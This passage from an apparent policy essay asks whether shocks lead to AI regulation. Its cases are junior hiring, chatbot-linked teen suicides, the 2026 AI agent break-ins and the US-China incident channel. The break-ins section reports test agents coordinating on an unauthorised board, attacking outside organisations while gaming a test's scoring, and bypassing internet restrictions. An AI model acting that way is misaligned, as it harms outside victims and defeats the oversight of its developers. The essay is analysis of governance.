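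Layoffs are also a poor guide to what has happened to young workers, because the gap in the ADP data came from hiring. If a government responded to Block's layoffs by making dismissals more expensive, firms might become more cautious about taking on beginners, which would worsen the problem that layoffs don't reveal.

### How deaths made reliance on chatbots visible

People who talk to a chatbot every evening may gradually come to prefer it to their friends, with no identifiable moment when the change happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the parts of culture where AI could displace people.

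This reliance briefly became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with a newer one. Many users said they had lost a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. This shock worked against human independence, because the people affected demanded their chatbot back.

Governments responded to the suicides of teenagers who had been talking with chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

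| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to provide information, and parents testify in the Senate |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | A New York law on AI companions takes effect |
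| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families |
| July 2026 | China's rules on human-like AI services take effect |

California's law came a little over 14 months after the first lawsuit. Regulators moved faster after the flash crash, introducing circuit breakers in five weeks. The response to Robodebt took much longer than either, even though far more people had demonstrably suffered.

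The deaths had several features that the loss of junior jobs lacks. Each had a date, a named victim whose parents were willing to speak in public, and a company to sue. Perhaps most importantly, the conversations survived, whereas an unsuccessful job applicant has no such transcript. The families' lawyers could quote what the chatbot had written on particular nights, and anybody could read it and form an opinion.

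### What the rules cover

California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to publish it. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also have the chatbot suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law is narrower, but it requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI, whatever the user's age.

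Most of this concerns self-harm and children. The reminders come closest to addressing reliance, but a user can dismiss one and continue. An earlier version of California's bill would have required operators to stop their chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, saying it could amount to a total ban.

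The FTC asked about reliance more directly. Its inquiry covered how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. But the FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, and such a study does not itself impose any obligation.

Chinese regulators treated dependence as a harm in its own right. Their draft rules, published in December 2025, would bar providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to stop after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. Much of this would apply to adults as well. One drawback is that companies can detect emotional dependence only by monitoring users' emotions, probably with AI.

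China's rules seem less driven by particular deaths than the American laws. If so, the rules that came closest to addressing the slow change were the ones that depended least on a shock. Chinese regulators already limited how long minors could play online games, so they had a model for treating heavy use as a problem. American legislators were responding to grieving parents, and understandably wrote laws about how those parents' children had died.

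In late 2025, Character.AI went further than any American law required and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This reduces reliance for one age group at one company, provided the company can tell who is under 18. Adults can still rely on the chatbots as much as they like, and there is a good case for letting them. Many lonely people find these conversations comforting, and a government that limited them would be interfering in private life to prevent a harm that most users don't report.

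### The dispute over causation in court

The lawsuits publicized the link to AI but did not prove it. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents argued that the chatbot had also discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the conversations went on for months.

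In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined to rule, at that early stage, that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they leave the causal question open and may keep internal company documents from becoming public at a trial.

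Legislators acted without waiting for an answer, as regulators had after the flash crash. In the case of the teenager who talked with a chatbot, a plausible connection and a sympathetic victim were enough. The evidence that AI reduces junior hiring is arguably no weaker scientifically and covers far more people, but nobody can identify a particular person who wasn't hired because of AI.

### No international response to either change

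No international body appears to have adopted binding rules in response to either change, though international organisations have studied the labour market. Rost and Stephany cite an International Monetary Fund working paper on 110 economies, which found that job advertisements for exposed occupations fell in relative terms after ChatGPT's release, but did not fall significantly more for junior positions. The International Labour Organization has a mandate over work and can draft binding treaties, but it would need to know what to prohibit. A rule against hiring too few beginners would be hard to write and even harder to enforce.

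Better indicators could partly make up for the lack of a shock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish theirs regularly so that others can follow the gap. But the ADP sample has few very small firms and overrepresents occupations exposed to AI, and its results differ from those of national surveys. To use such figures as a trigger for action, governments would need comparable data from several countries and an agreed way to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

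The closest thing to an international rule on chatbots is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and bans some harmful manipulation. It became law before Garcia sued, so it was not a response to these cases. The deaths that attracted the most attention were of people in the United States who used American products, and American courts and legislatures could deal with them. People in most countries use the same chatbots, so a foreign government could one day have a complaint like Sweden's after Chernobyl. Even then, it would probably complain about a death, and its own citizens would have chosen to use the chatbot.

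## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the international response

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, in several cases during tests by their developers. The developers confirmed AI's part in these events, so nobody had to infer it from payroll data or wait for a court to rule on it. About ten weeks after the best-known break-in, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. It is the nearest thing yet to a crisis body for AI, but the two governments may have been working towards it anyway, and it may be of little use against a gradual loss of control.

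### What the agents did

The best-documented attack hit Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. A large group of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the company from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, as it describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

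METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is a small example of the problem behind Christiano's slow decline, in which AI systems pursue a measured result at the expense of what people wanted.

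Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In June, an AI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Meta and Google also made disclosures.

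Delegation contributed to the July attack. Reading the agents' messages and files at one minute each would have taken a person almost 1,200 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. A company that runs so many agents has to rely on software to watch them. But this delegation took place inside an AI laboratory, so the attack showed little about how far hospitals, ministries or banks had come to depend on AI, which is most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

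Several of the break-ins started inside laboratories. Christiano feared that the public might never see early failures there, but people learned of these break-ins partly because the agents got out of the laboratories.

### Who knew, and when

Most of the 2026 incidents were not focusing events under Birkland's definition, which requires officials and the public to learn of an event at virtually the same time.

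| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | June | 10 September, when the news reached the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents |
| OpenAI agent's use of an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face case comes closest to meeting the criterion, and there the victim announced the attack. The Medicare case is the furthest from meeting it. The victim was a government, which took at least ten weeks to find out.

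Birkland's criterion concerns only officials and the public. AI incidents also involve a company, which may learn of the incident before either group or be the only one able to discover it. A company that learns first can fix the fault, then disclose the incident and the fix together. It can also announce several incidents at once, as Anthropic did with three in July, so that they make news only once.

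Delay has some advantages. A company that announces an incident within hours may get the cause wrong, and may reveal a weakness to other attackers before anyone has fixed it. METR's report, published six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, gave the public a much better explanation than it would have had in July. Scientists needed almost three years to explain the ozone hole. But delay helps the public only if outsiders eventually examine the evidence, which they can't do for an incident they have never heard of.

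### Attention without a single demand

The break-ins visibly affected people who already followed AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules. One was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

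It is harder to tell how much the break-ins mattered to everyone else, because by November American voters had other reasons to think about AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes how voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, which people dislike for their noise and pollution. It also describes how political pressure from the November outages led President Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

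Hardly anyone was affected by the attack on Hugging Face in the way people are affected by a noisy data centre nearby or an outage that grounds their flight. The break-ins were clearly linked to AI but did little damage that the public could feel. The outages did a lot of damage, but their link to AI was doubtful. A politician could use both to argue that AI needed rules, but each would require different ones.

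### What companies and Washington did

The companies responded fastest. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). That month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

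OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a model planned for release in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

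These pauses stopped the machines for days or weeks while people worked out what had gone wrong, something no regulator did after the flash crash. However, each company decided for itself when to pause and was free to decide when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the August pause and began releasing its new flagship model less than a week later.

The American government did less. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary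 and no court can enforce it.

The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it may not have been a response to the break-ins.

Bills that would make companies report AI incidents to the federal government have stalled in Congress. Some members want to go much further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and said "it can't wait until 2027". The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, so the bills may have a better chance from January, though Trump can veto them.

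### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council is potentially the world's most powerful crisis body because it can impose obligations on every UN member, but a briefing only informs the Council's members. To go further, the Council would have to treat AI as a matter of international peace and security, and the United States and China can each veto any such decision.

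China and the United States disagree about what the UN should do. In a Council debate on settling conflicts during rapid technological change, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked members to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology (Elbalad News' *الصين*). He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, which sounds like a reference to American limits on chip exports. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

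A broad UN agreement was therefore unlikely, however alarming the companies' evidence was. On the day of the briefing, Chinese leader Xi Jinping arrived near Washington for talks with Trump. Those talks produced the year's only new international mechanism specifically for AI incidents.

### The agreement of 25 September

The groundwork came from trade negotiations. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI the weekend before Xi's visit, as part of their eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met.

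The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. According to both texts, the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small. The American text has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI", and puts the next exchange "by" November 2026 rather than "in" November.

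In Signé's terms, this was an agenda window. Two governments recognised a problem, promised to act and left the bargaining for later. The announcement came 74 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. After Chernobyl, governments took 153 days to adopt two conventions, but those contained binding duties, and the first was in force a month later.

Trump also showed little interest in sharing. On 26 September he said that the United States was at least a year ahead, that he was "not looking to open it up", and that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days earlier, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had contrasted the private talks on guardrails with Trump's public rejection of them.

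It is unclear whether China gave anything up for the agreement. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the channel reflected American thinking. China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach that included ethical rules and procedures for keeping AI under human control, while the United States wanted one limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman restated China's support for the UN and its willingness to keep talking to Washington. He did not say whether China's position had changed. If the journalist was right, the negotiators agreed on what both countries could accept and left out human control of AI.

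### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and the November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is the first sign in this process of interest in how much people delegate to AI.

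Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of APEC, a forum of Asian and Pacific economies. At first only China published an account of their meeting. According to that account, printed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summit adopted a general statement and documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

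The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, but the announcement was a change, because he had resisted AI regulation until then.

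The military understanding is the only part of the international response that would directly limit delegation, but it is also the vaguest. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account does not mention limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Its origin also predates the break-ins, since Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

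The November exchange is harder to assess. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing the agenda through their trade consultations. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

There were reasons for it to slip. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought this scandal had probably made AI safety talks less likely. She said Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

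### Would there have been a channel without the break-ins?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and Xi had agreed at their May summit in Beijing to hold talks on AI. Chow (2026) described that agreement in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* on 11 July, the day the attack began and five days before it became public. Former American officials were already arguing for the talks, saying they would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

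Other factors could also have led the American government to a warning system. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two armed forces were already expanding their contacts to prevent accidents at sea, so officials had a recent example of a channel to follow. A state visit also creates pressure to announce something, and an agreement to send warnings requires little of either side.

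The break-ins more plausibly affected what the talks produced. The May agreement was to hold talks about AI safety, which could have begun with testing standards or military uses. By September, the first concrete result was a way to report incidents, which the United States had proposed. American officials had several incidents to consider over the summer, including one in which a government was the victim and found out months later. These incidents very likely influenced the proposal.

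The only evidence for this, however, is the order of events. The official wording on the channel doesn't mention Hugging Face, Medicare or any other case, and Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to manage competition. The ozone treaty's negotiators also left the Antarctic findings out of their formal case, but at least two of them later described what had influenced the delegates. Nobody has yet done that for the AI channel. Most likely, the break-ins helped turn a planned conversation into a promise about incidents but weren't the reason the governments were talking.

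The November "guardrails" are even harder to trace to the break-ins. NPR linked Trump's change of tone to that month's outages. If he was responding to the outages, whose link to AI is doubtful, they influenced him more than the break-ins had.

### What the channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the channel between the two governments to the Cold War "red telephone". An important flaw in the comparison is that neither government runs most of the AI agents that might cause an incident, whereas an American president who used the hotline to Moscow controlled the missiles he was talking about. Each government can warn the other only about what companies have told it.

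If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, a useful warning would have needed several steps.

1. OpenAI would have had to realise that the agents were its own, which took until a week after the attack had ended.
2. It would have had to tell the American government. No federal law of the kind that has stalled in Congress would have made it do so.
3. Officials would have had to decide that the attack was serious enough. The governments have published no threshold for that.
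4. They would have needed somebody to contact in Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not name who would staff the channel.
5. The Chinese side would have had to know what to do next, which the statements do not cover either.

Negotiators could fill most of these gaps in a few meetings, but the duty on companies to report incidents needs national law, which the two presidents cannot create by agreement. The duty should probably begin when a company suspects an incident, because a company that must report every confirmed incident has some reason not to confirm them. It should cover tests as well as products, since the July attack and Anthropic's first three break-ins all began in tests. A very short deadline would bring false alarms, but those are easier to correct than a ten-week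 silence.

In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could prevent some incidents, whereas a channel is only for reporting them. But they would not have stopped the July attack unless they had also applied to a developer's own tests.

The channel also connects only two countries, and Australia is not one of them, so the Australian government would not have learned of the Medicare case any sooner if a similar arrangement had existed in June. The Hugging Face case would probably not have qualified either, because one American company's agents had attacked another American company. By comparison, the IAEA's notification convention requires countries to warn any state that an accident may affect.

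Each warning would also reveal something about the sender. An American official who reported that a model had escaped its restrictions would have to describe what it could do, and Trump has said that he doesn't want to share such knowledge with a rival. Chinese officials have the same reason to stay silent. Foreign detectors can expose a government that stays silent about a radiation leak. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may also leave traces, but investigators may not be able to tell whose agent it was or whether someone sent it on purpose.

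That last uncertainty is also the best argument for having the channel. If an agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory attacked American hospitals, a quick message from Beijing might keep the United States from treating an accident as an act of war. The message could be useful even if it were incomplete and revealed little about the model, but it would have to be credible, which is why Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first crisis.

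Military contacts suggest how long that habit takes to form. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month. Yet the memorandum on preventing accidents that the two sides promised in September was still unfinished in early December, even though they agree on what a collision is. Progress was slow partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

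Being linked to trade negotiations gives the AI dialogue senior sponsors and regular meetings, which new diplomatic bodies often lack. But the current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a government angry about chips or rare earths could cancel the AI talks in protest.

### Could slow delegation ever trigger it?

The two governments have described the channel as a way to share news of incidents, and Bessent added that these should be serious. An incident happens on a particular date, and somebody can report it. Gradually delegating work to AI might eventually cause one, such as a blackout that operators can't reverse because they have forgotten how to run the grid by hand. The channel could then carry a warning about the blackout, but the operators would already have lost the skill.

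Military decisions show the problem most clearly because the presidents have at least said that people must stay involved in them. Suppose both navies use AI to advise captains on how to respond to approaching ships. In the first year, captains reject one recommendation in five. The system is usually right and captains rarely have time to check it, so after five years they reject almost none. A person still approves every action, so neither government has broken the Shenzhen understanding, and neither has an incident to report until two ships collide or one opens fire.

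Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA about a similar problem. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He expects fatal mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Dutch benefit officials also signed off on decisions they had little freedom to change, and their formal approval did not protect anyone.

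The dialogue is more promising than the channel for this purpose. Its subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include slow risks, and it can meet without an emergency. The two navies could agree to exchange a few figures every year, such as how often captains reject the system's advice and how long they take to decide. A sharp fall in these figures could then trigger a meeting, much as Kasirzadeh's thresholds would. Governments would be reluctant to publish such numbers and could falsify them, but each side would have a strong interest in the other's figures, because American sailors are in more danger if Chinese captains stop questioning their machines, and vice versa.

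That shared interest mostly disappears outside the military. If the American government lets AI systems decide who gets a pension, China has no reason to object, and may be glad that a rival is making itself fragile. A government that reported its own dependence on AI would reveal a weakness. Both countries would probably treat the subject as a domestic matter, as governments did with nuclear safety before Chernobyl.

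The idea has begun to reach influential people. VOA quotes a 22 November essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was writing about a general trend, and citing a single incident would not have illustrated it better. A diplomat who wanted to put this concern on the agenda could start from Bessent's remark about human judgement, but would need to propose something that two rivals could count.

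## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases. Chernobyl and the ozone hole did not involve delegation to machines, so for those two cases the last column shows whether governments limited the activity that caused the harm.

| Case | Shock | Delay before the public knew | First national rule | First international rule | Limit on delegation or the harmful activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
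| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reactor explosion | Nearly three days | Emergency food restrictions | Notification treaty, in force after 6 months | None |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Discovery of severe losses | Several years | US law of 1977, before the shock | Montreal Protocol, in force after about 3½ years | CFCs halved, later phased out |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sudden collapse in share prices | None | Circuit breakers, after 5 weeks | Non-binding advice after 17 months, EU law after 7 years 8 months | None |
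| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransomware in at least 100 countries | None | None binding | None | None |
| CrowdStrike, 2024, and AWS, 2025 | Crashes and outages | None | None | None | A few company controls |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Findings by journalists and parliament | About 7 to 9 years | Proportional repayments, December 2019 | None clearly linked | Risk model shut down |
| Robodebt, Australia | Public exposure, then a court ruling | Over a year | End of debts based only on averaged income, November 2019 | None clearly linked | One automated calculation |
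| Entry-level jobs | None | No moment of exposure | None | None | None |
| Companion chatbots | Suicides of teenagers | About 8 months in the first case | New York law, in force November 2025 | None | Reminders and breaks |
| AI agent break-ins, 2026 | Attacks on Hugging Face and others | Days to several months | None binding | US–China promise of an incident channel, after 10 weeks | Unwritten understanding on military decisions |

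Only Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to binding worldwide rules, and only the ozone treaty reduced the cause of the harm. National governments and companies did take a few decisions back from automated systems, usually one system at a time. How long the harm stayed hidden made little difference to the international result. Everyone could see the flash crash as it happened, yet it produced no treaty, while the ozone losses led to one even though scientists took years to notice them.

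### Crises as a way out of deadlock

Chatham House takes the hopeful view. It argues that governments can't currently agree on binding AI rules because the United States and China put national advantage first, companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and countries no longer agree on basic facts. A crisis could change this by making inaction more costly than cooperation. The paper names four factors that determine whether it does:

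- framing, which affects whether people see an isolated failure or a shared international threat
- legitimate authority, so that somebody whom others accept can decide quickly
- institutional pathways, such as legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures
- incentives that are aligned well enough for governments and companies to keep the new rules once attention fades.

Chatham House's main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values worldwide. All the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at about the same time, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, and experts understood fairly well how trouble spread from one bank to another. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum and created the Financial Stability Board.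 Regulators then agreed on Basel III, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Chatham House acknowledges that the response's success is still disputed and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

One of these reforms comes closer to a rule against a slow buildup than anything in the table. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements, even if there has been no crisis. Regulators could similarly score AI suppliers by how many hospitals, banks and ministries depend on each one. That would discourage dependence on a single supplier, though not dependence on AI in general.

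COVID-19 is the paper's example of failed cooperation. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency, but governments did not coordinate their responses. China imposed strict controls on movement, while Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Chatham House blames the lack of cooperation on disputes about the virus's origin, political fights over expert advice, competition for vaccines, and the WHO's lack of enforcement power. Important commitments in the later Pandemic Agreement, such as fair access to vaccines, are still not binding.

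The paper therefore recommends preparing for an AI crisis, starting by drafting treaty texts. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, another group of industrial chemicals, under the Montreal Protocol. They could move quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Drafters of an AI treaty would need to settle its main obligations and its approach to compliance beforehand, and write separate modules that governments could choose from to fit the crisis.

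Each government would also define conditions that automatically activate emergency powers. Officials could then, for example, demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system, within limits set by the courts. The paper also proposes giving AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formal crisis duties in addition to their research. Their international network could send joint teams of experts, as the WHO does during disease outbreaks.

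These proposals would mostly help governments respond faster. Most of the triggers Chatham House discusses are incidents, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon. A government could add a way of measuring dependence on AI to its list of triggers, but it would have to decide beforehand that too much dependence is an emergency.

### How well the four factors fit

Institutional pathways explain more of the difference between the cases than any other factor. Governments could use the IAEA after Chernobyl, and they had already asked the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks before the ozone hole came to light. They had no comparable forum for WannaCry. After the flash crash, the international organisation of market regulators issued advice because it had no power to bind anyone. But COVID-19 shows that a pathway isn't sufficient, because the WHO had both a forum and a legal category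 for emergencies.

Incentives seem to affect how far a rule goes. Governments with nuclear plants wanted to reassure the public and accepted duties that let the plants keep running. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs. In share trading and cloud computing, automation was saving people money, so they kept it and made it more reliable.

However, incentives are hard to use for prediction because a shock can change them. A year before Chernobyl, American diplomats saw no prospect of a treaty on nuclear assistance. Anyone who looks for aligned incentives after governments have signed a treaty will probably find some.

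Authority mainly affected how quickly institutions acted. American regulators had clear powers over the stock market and used them within five weeks. But authorities can also protect a harmful practice. The highest Dutch court for benefit disputes upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years, and the tax authority relied on its rulings. An AI safety institute could be in a similar position if it had tested a model, found it acceptable and then had to lead the response when that model caused a disaster.

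Chatham House expects framing to widen the range of possible responses, and the cases roughly support this. But the framings that led to treaties described a physical danger from a particular source, such as fallout or ultraviolet radiation. Nobody has yet persuaded governments to treat a market crash or an outage as evidence that people have given up too much control.

The paper adds that the most productive crises harm all the major powers equally. The financial crisis fits this, but Chernobyl's fallout reached some countries and spared others, which gave Sweden and its neighbours a strong complaint against the Soviet Union. Unequal harm can help if the injured countries know who caused it and cannot stop it themselves.

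The four factors are a reasonable guide to whether an international rule will follow. They are much less useful for predicting whether the rule will limit delegation, because a financial regulator could have all four and still want only safer trading software.

### Leicht's objections to waiting for a shock

Some people in AI policy know that their proposals have no chance today and expect an AI disaster to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht thinks the disaster may not come in a form that helps their proposals. He accepts that shocks can help, but argues that few people have thought about what kind to expect.

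Leicht first doubts that near misses will attract attention. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first to get past them may be a determined group that does enormous damage. Before that, there would be only near misses, such as a laboratory test that catches an unreliable model before release, and he expects very few of these to make national headlines.

The cases suggest this is a little too strong. Three Mile Island by all accounts killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation in the United States. The break-ins of 2026 did little damage the public could feel, yet companies paused some of their training and two governments promised a channel. Those incidents had outside victims, though, and Leicht is probably right about failures that never leave the laboratory.

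His prediction about jobs closely matches the evidence on young workers. He expects consulting and software companies to hire slightly fewer people in each cohort, without any single month being bad enough to make the news. If voters demand action only after many people have lost out, the resulting policy will come too late to prevent that harm.

Leicht also thinks people will discover AI's role too late. After a cyberattack carried out with AI, the public would see dead screens and power cuts, but would learn much later, if ever, how the attackers had worked. Officials would tighten cybersecurity and take no action on AI. He compares this to COVID-19, where serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak started only years after the deaths began.

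In these cases, governments acted while the cause was still in dispute, as they did with the circuit breakers and California's chatbot law. But uncertainty about the cause probably affects which rule they choose, because officials can only regulate the part of the problem they see.

Leicht wants much more investment in quickly identifying AI's part in a harm, and Chatham House similarly recommends joint investigations by several countries. Moving quickly also risks blaming AI for harms it didn't cause. During the outages of November 2026, many people suspected AI within days, but the organisations involved mostly described ordinary technical faults.

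He also worries that the first big shock may be about a side issue. AI companies have the strongest reasons to prevent the worst harms, so a smaller, unexpected one may happen first. For example, a convincing fake video could cause a stock market panic and lead to new rules for social media platforms. The chatbot laws fit this pattern. They respond to a serious problem, but a legislator could work on suicide protocols for a year without learning anything about how ministries use AI.

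Luck matters too, because it affects which events people hear about. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research by Boydstun and her colleagues, who compared pairs of similar events in which only one dominated the news for a week or more. The difference depended partly on how dramatic the event was, and otherwise on how well it fitted recent stories and debates and how much room other news left for it. An AI incident that could start a national argument in a quiet week might therefore disappear from the news in a busy one.

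Finally, Leicht expects later shocks to have less effect than the first, because politicians and interest groups will already have formed beliefs, taken positions and drafted laws. He compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to the German threat by working harder on a line of fortifications that German forces later went around.

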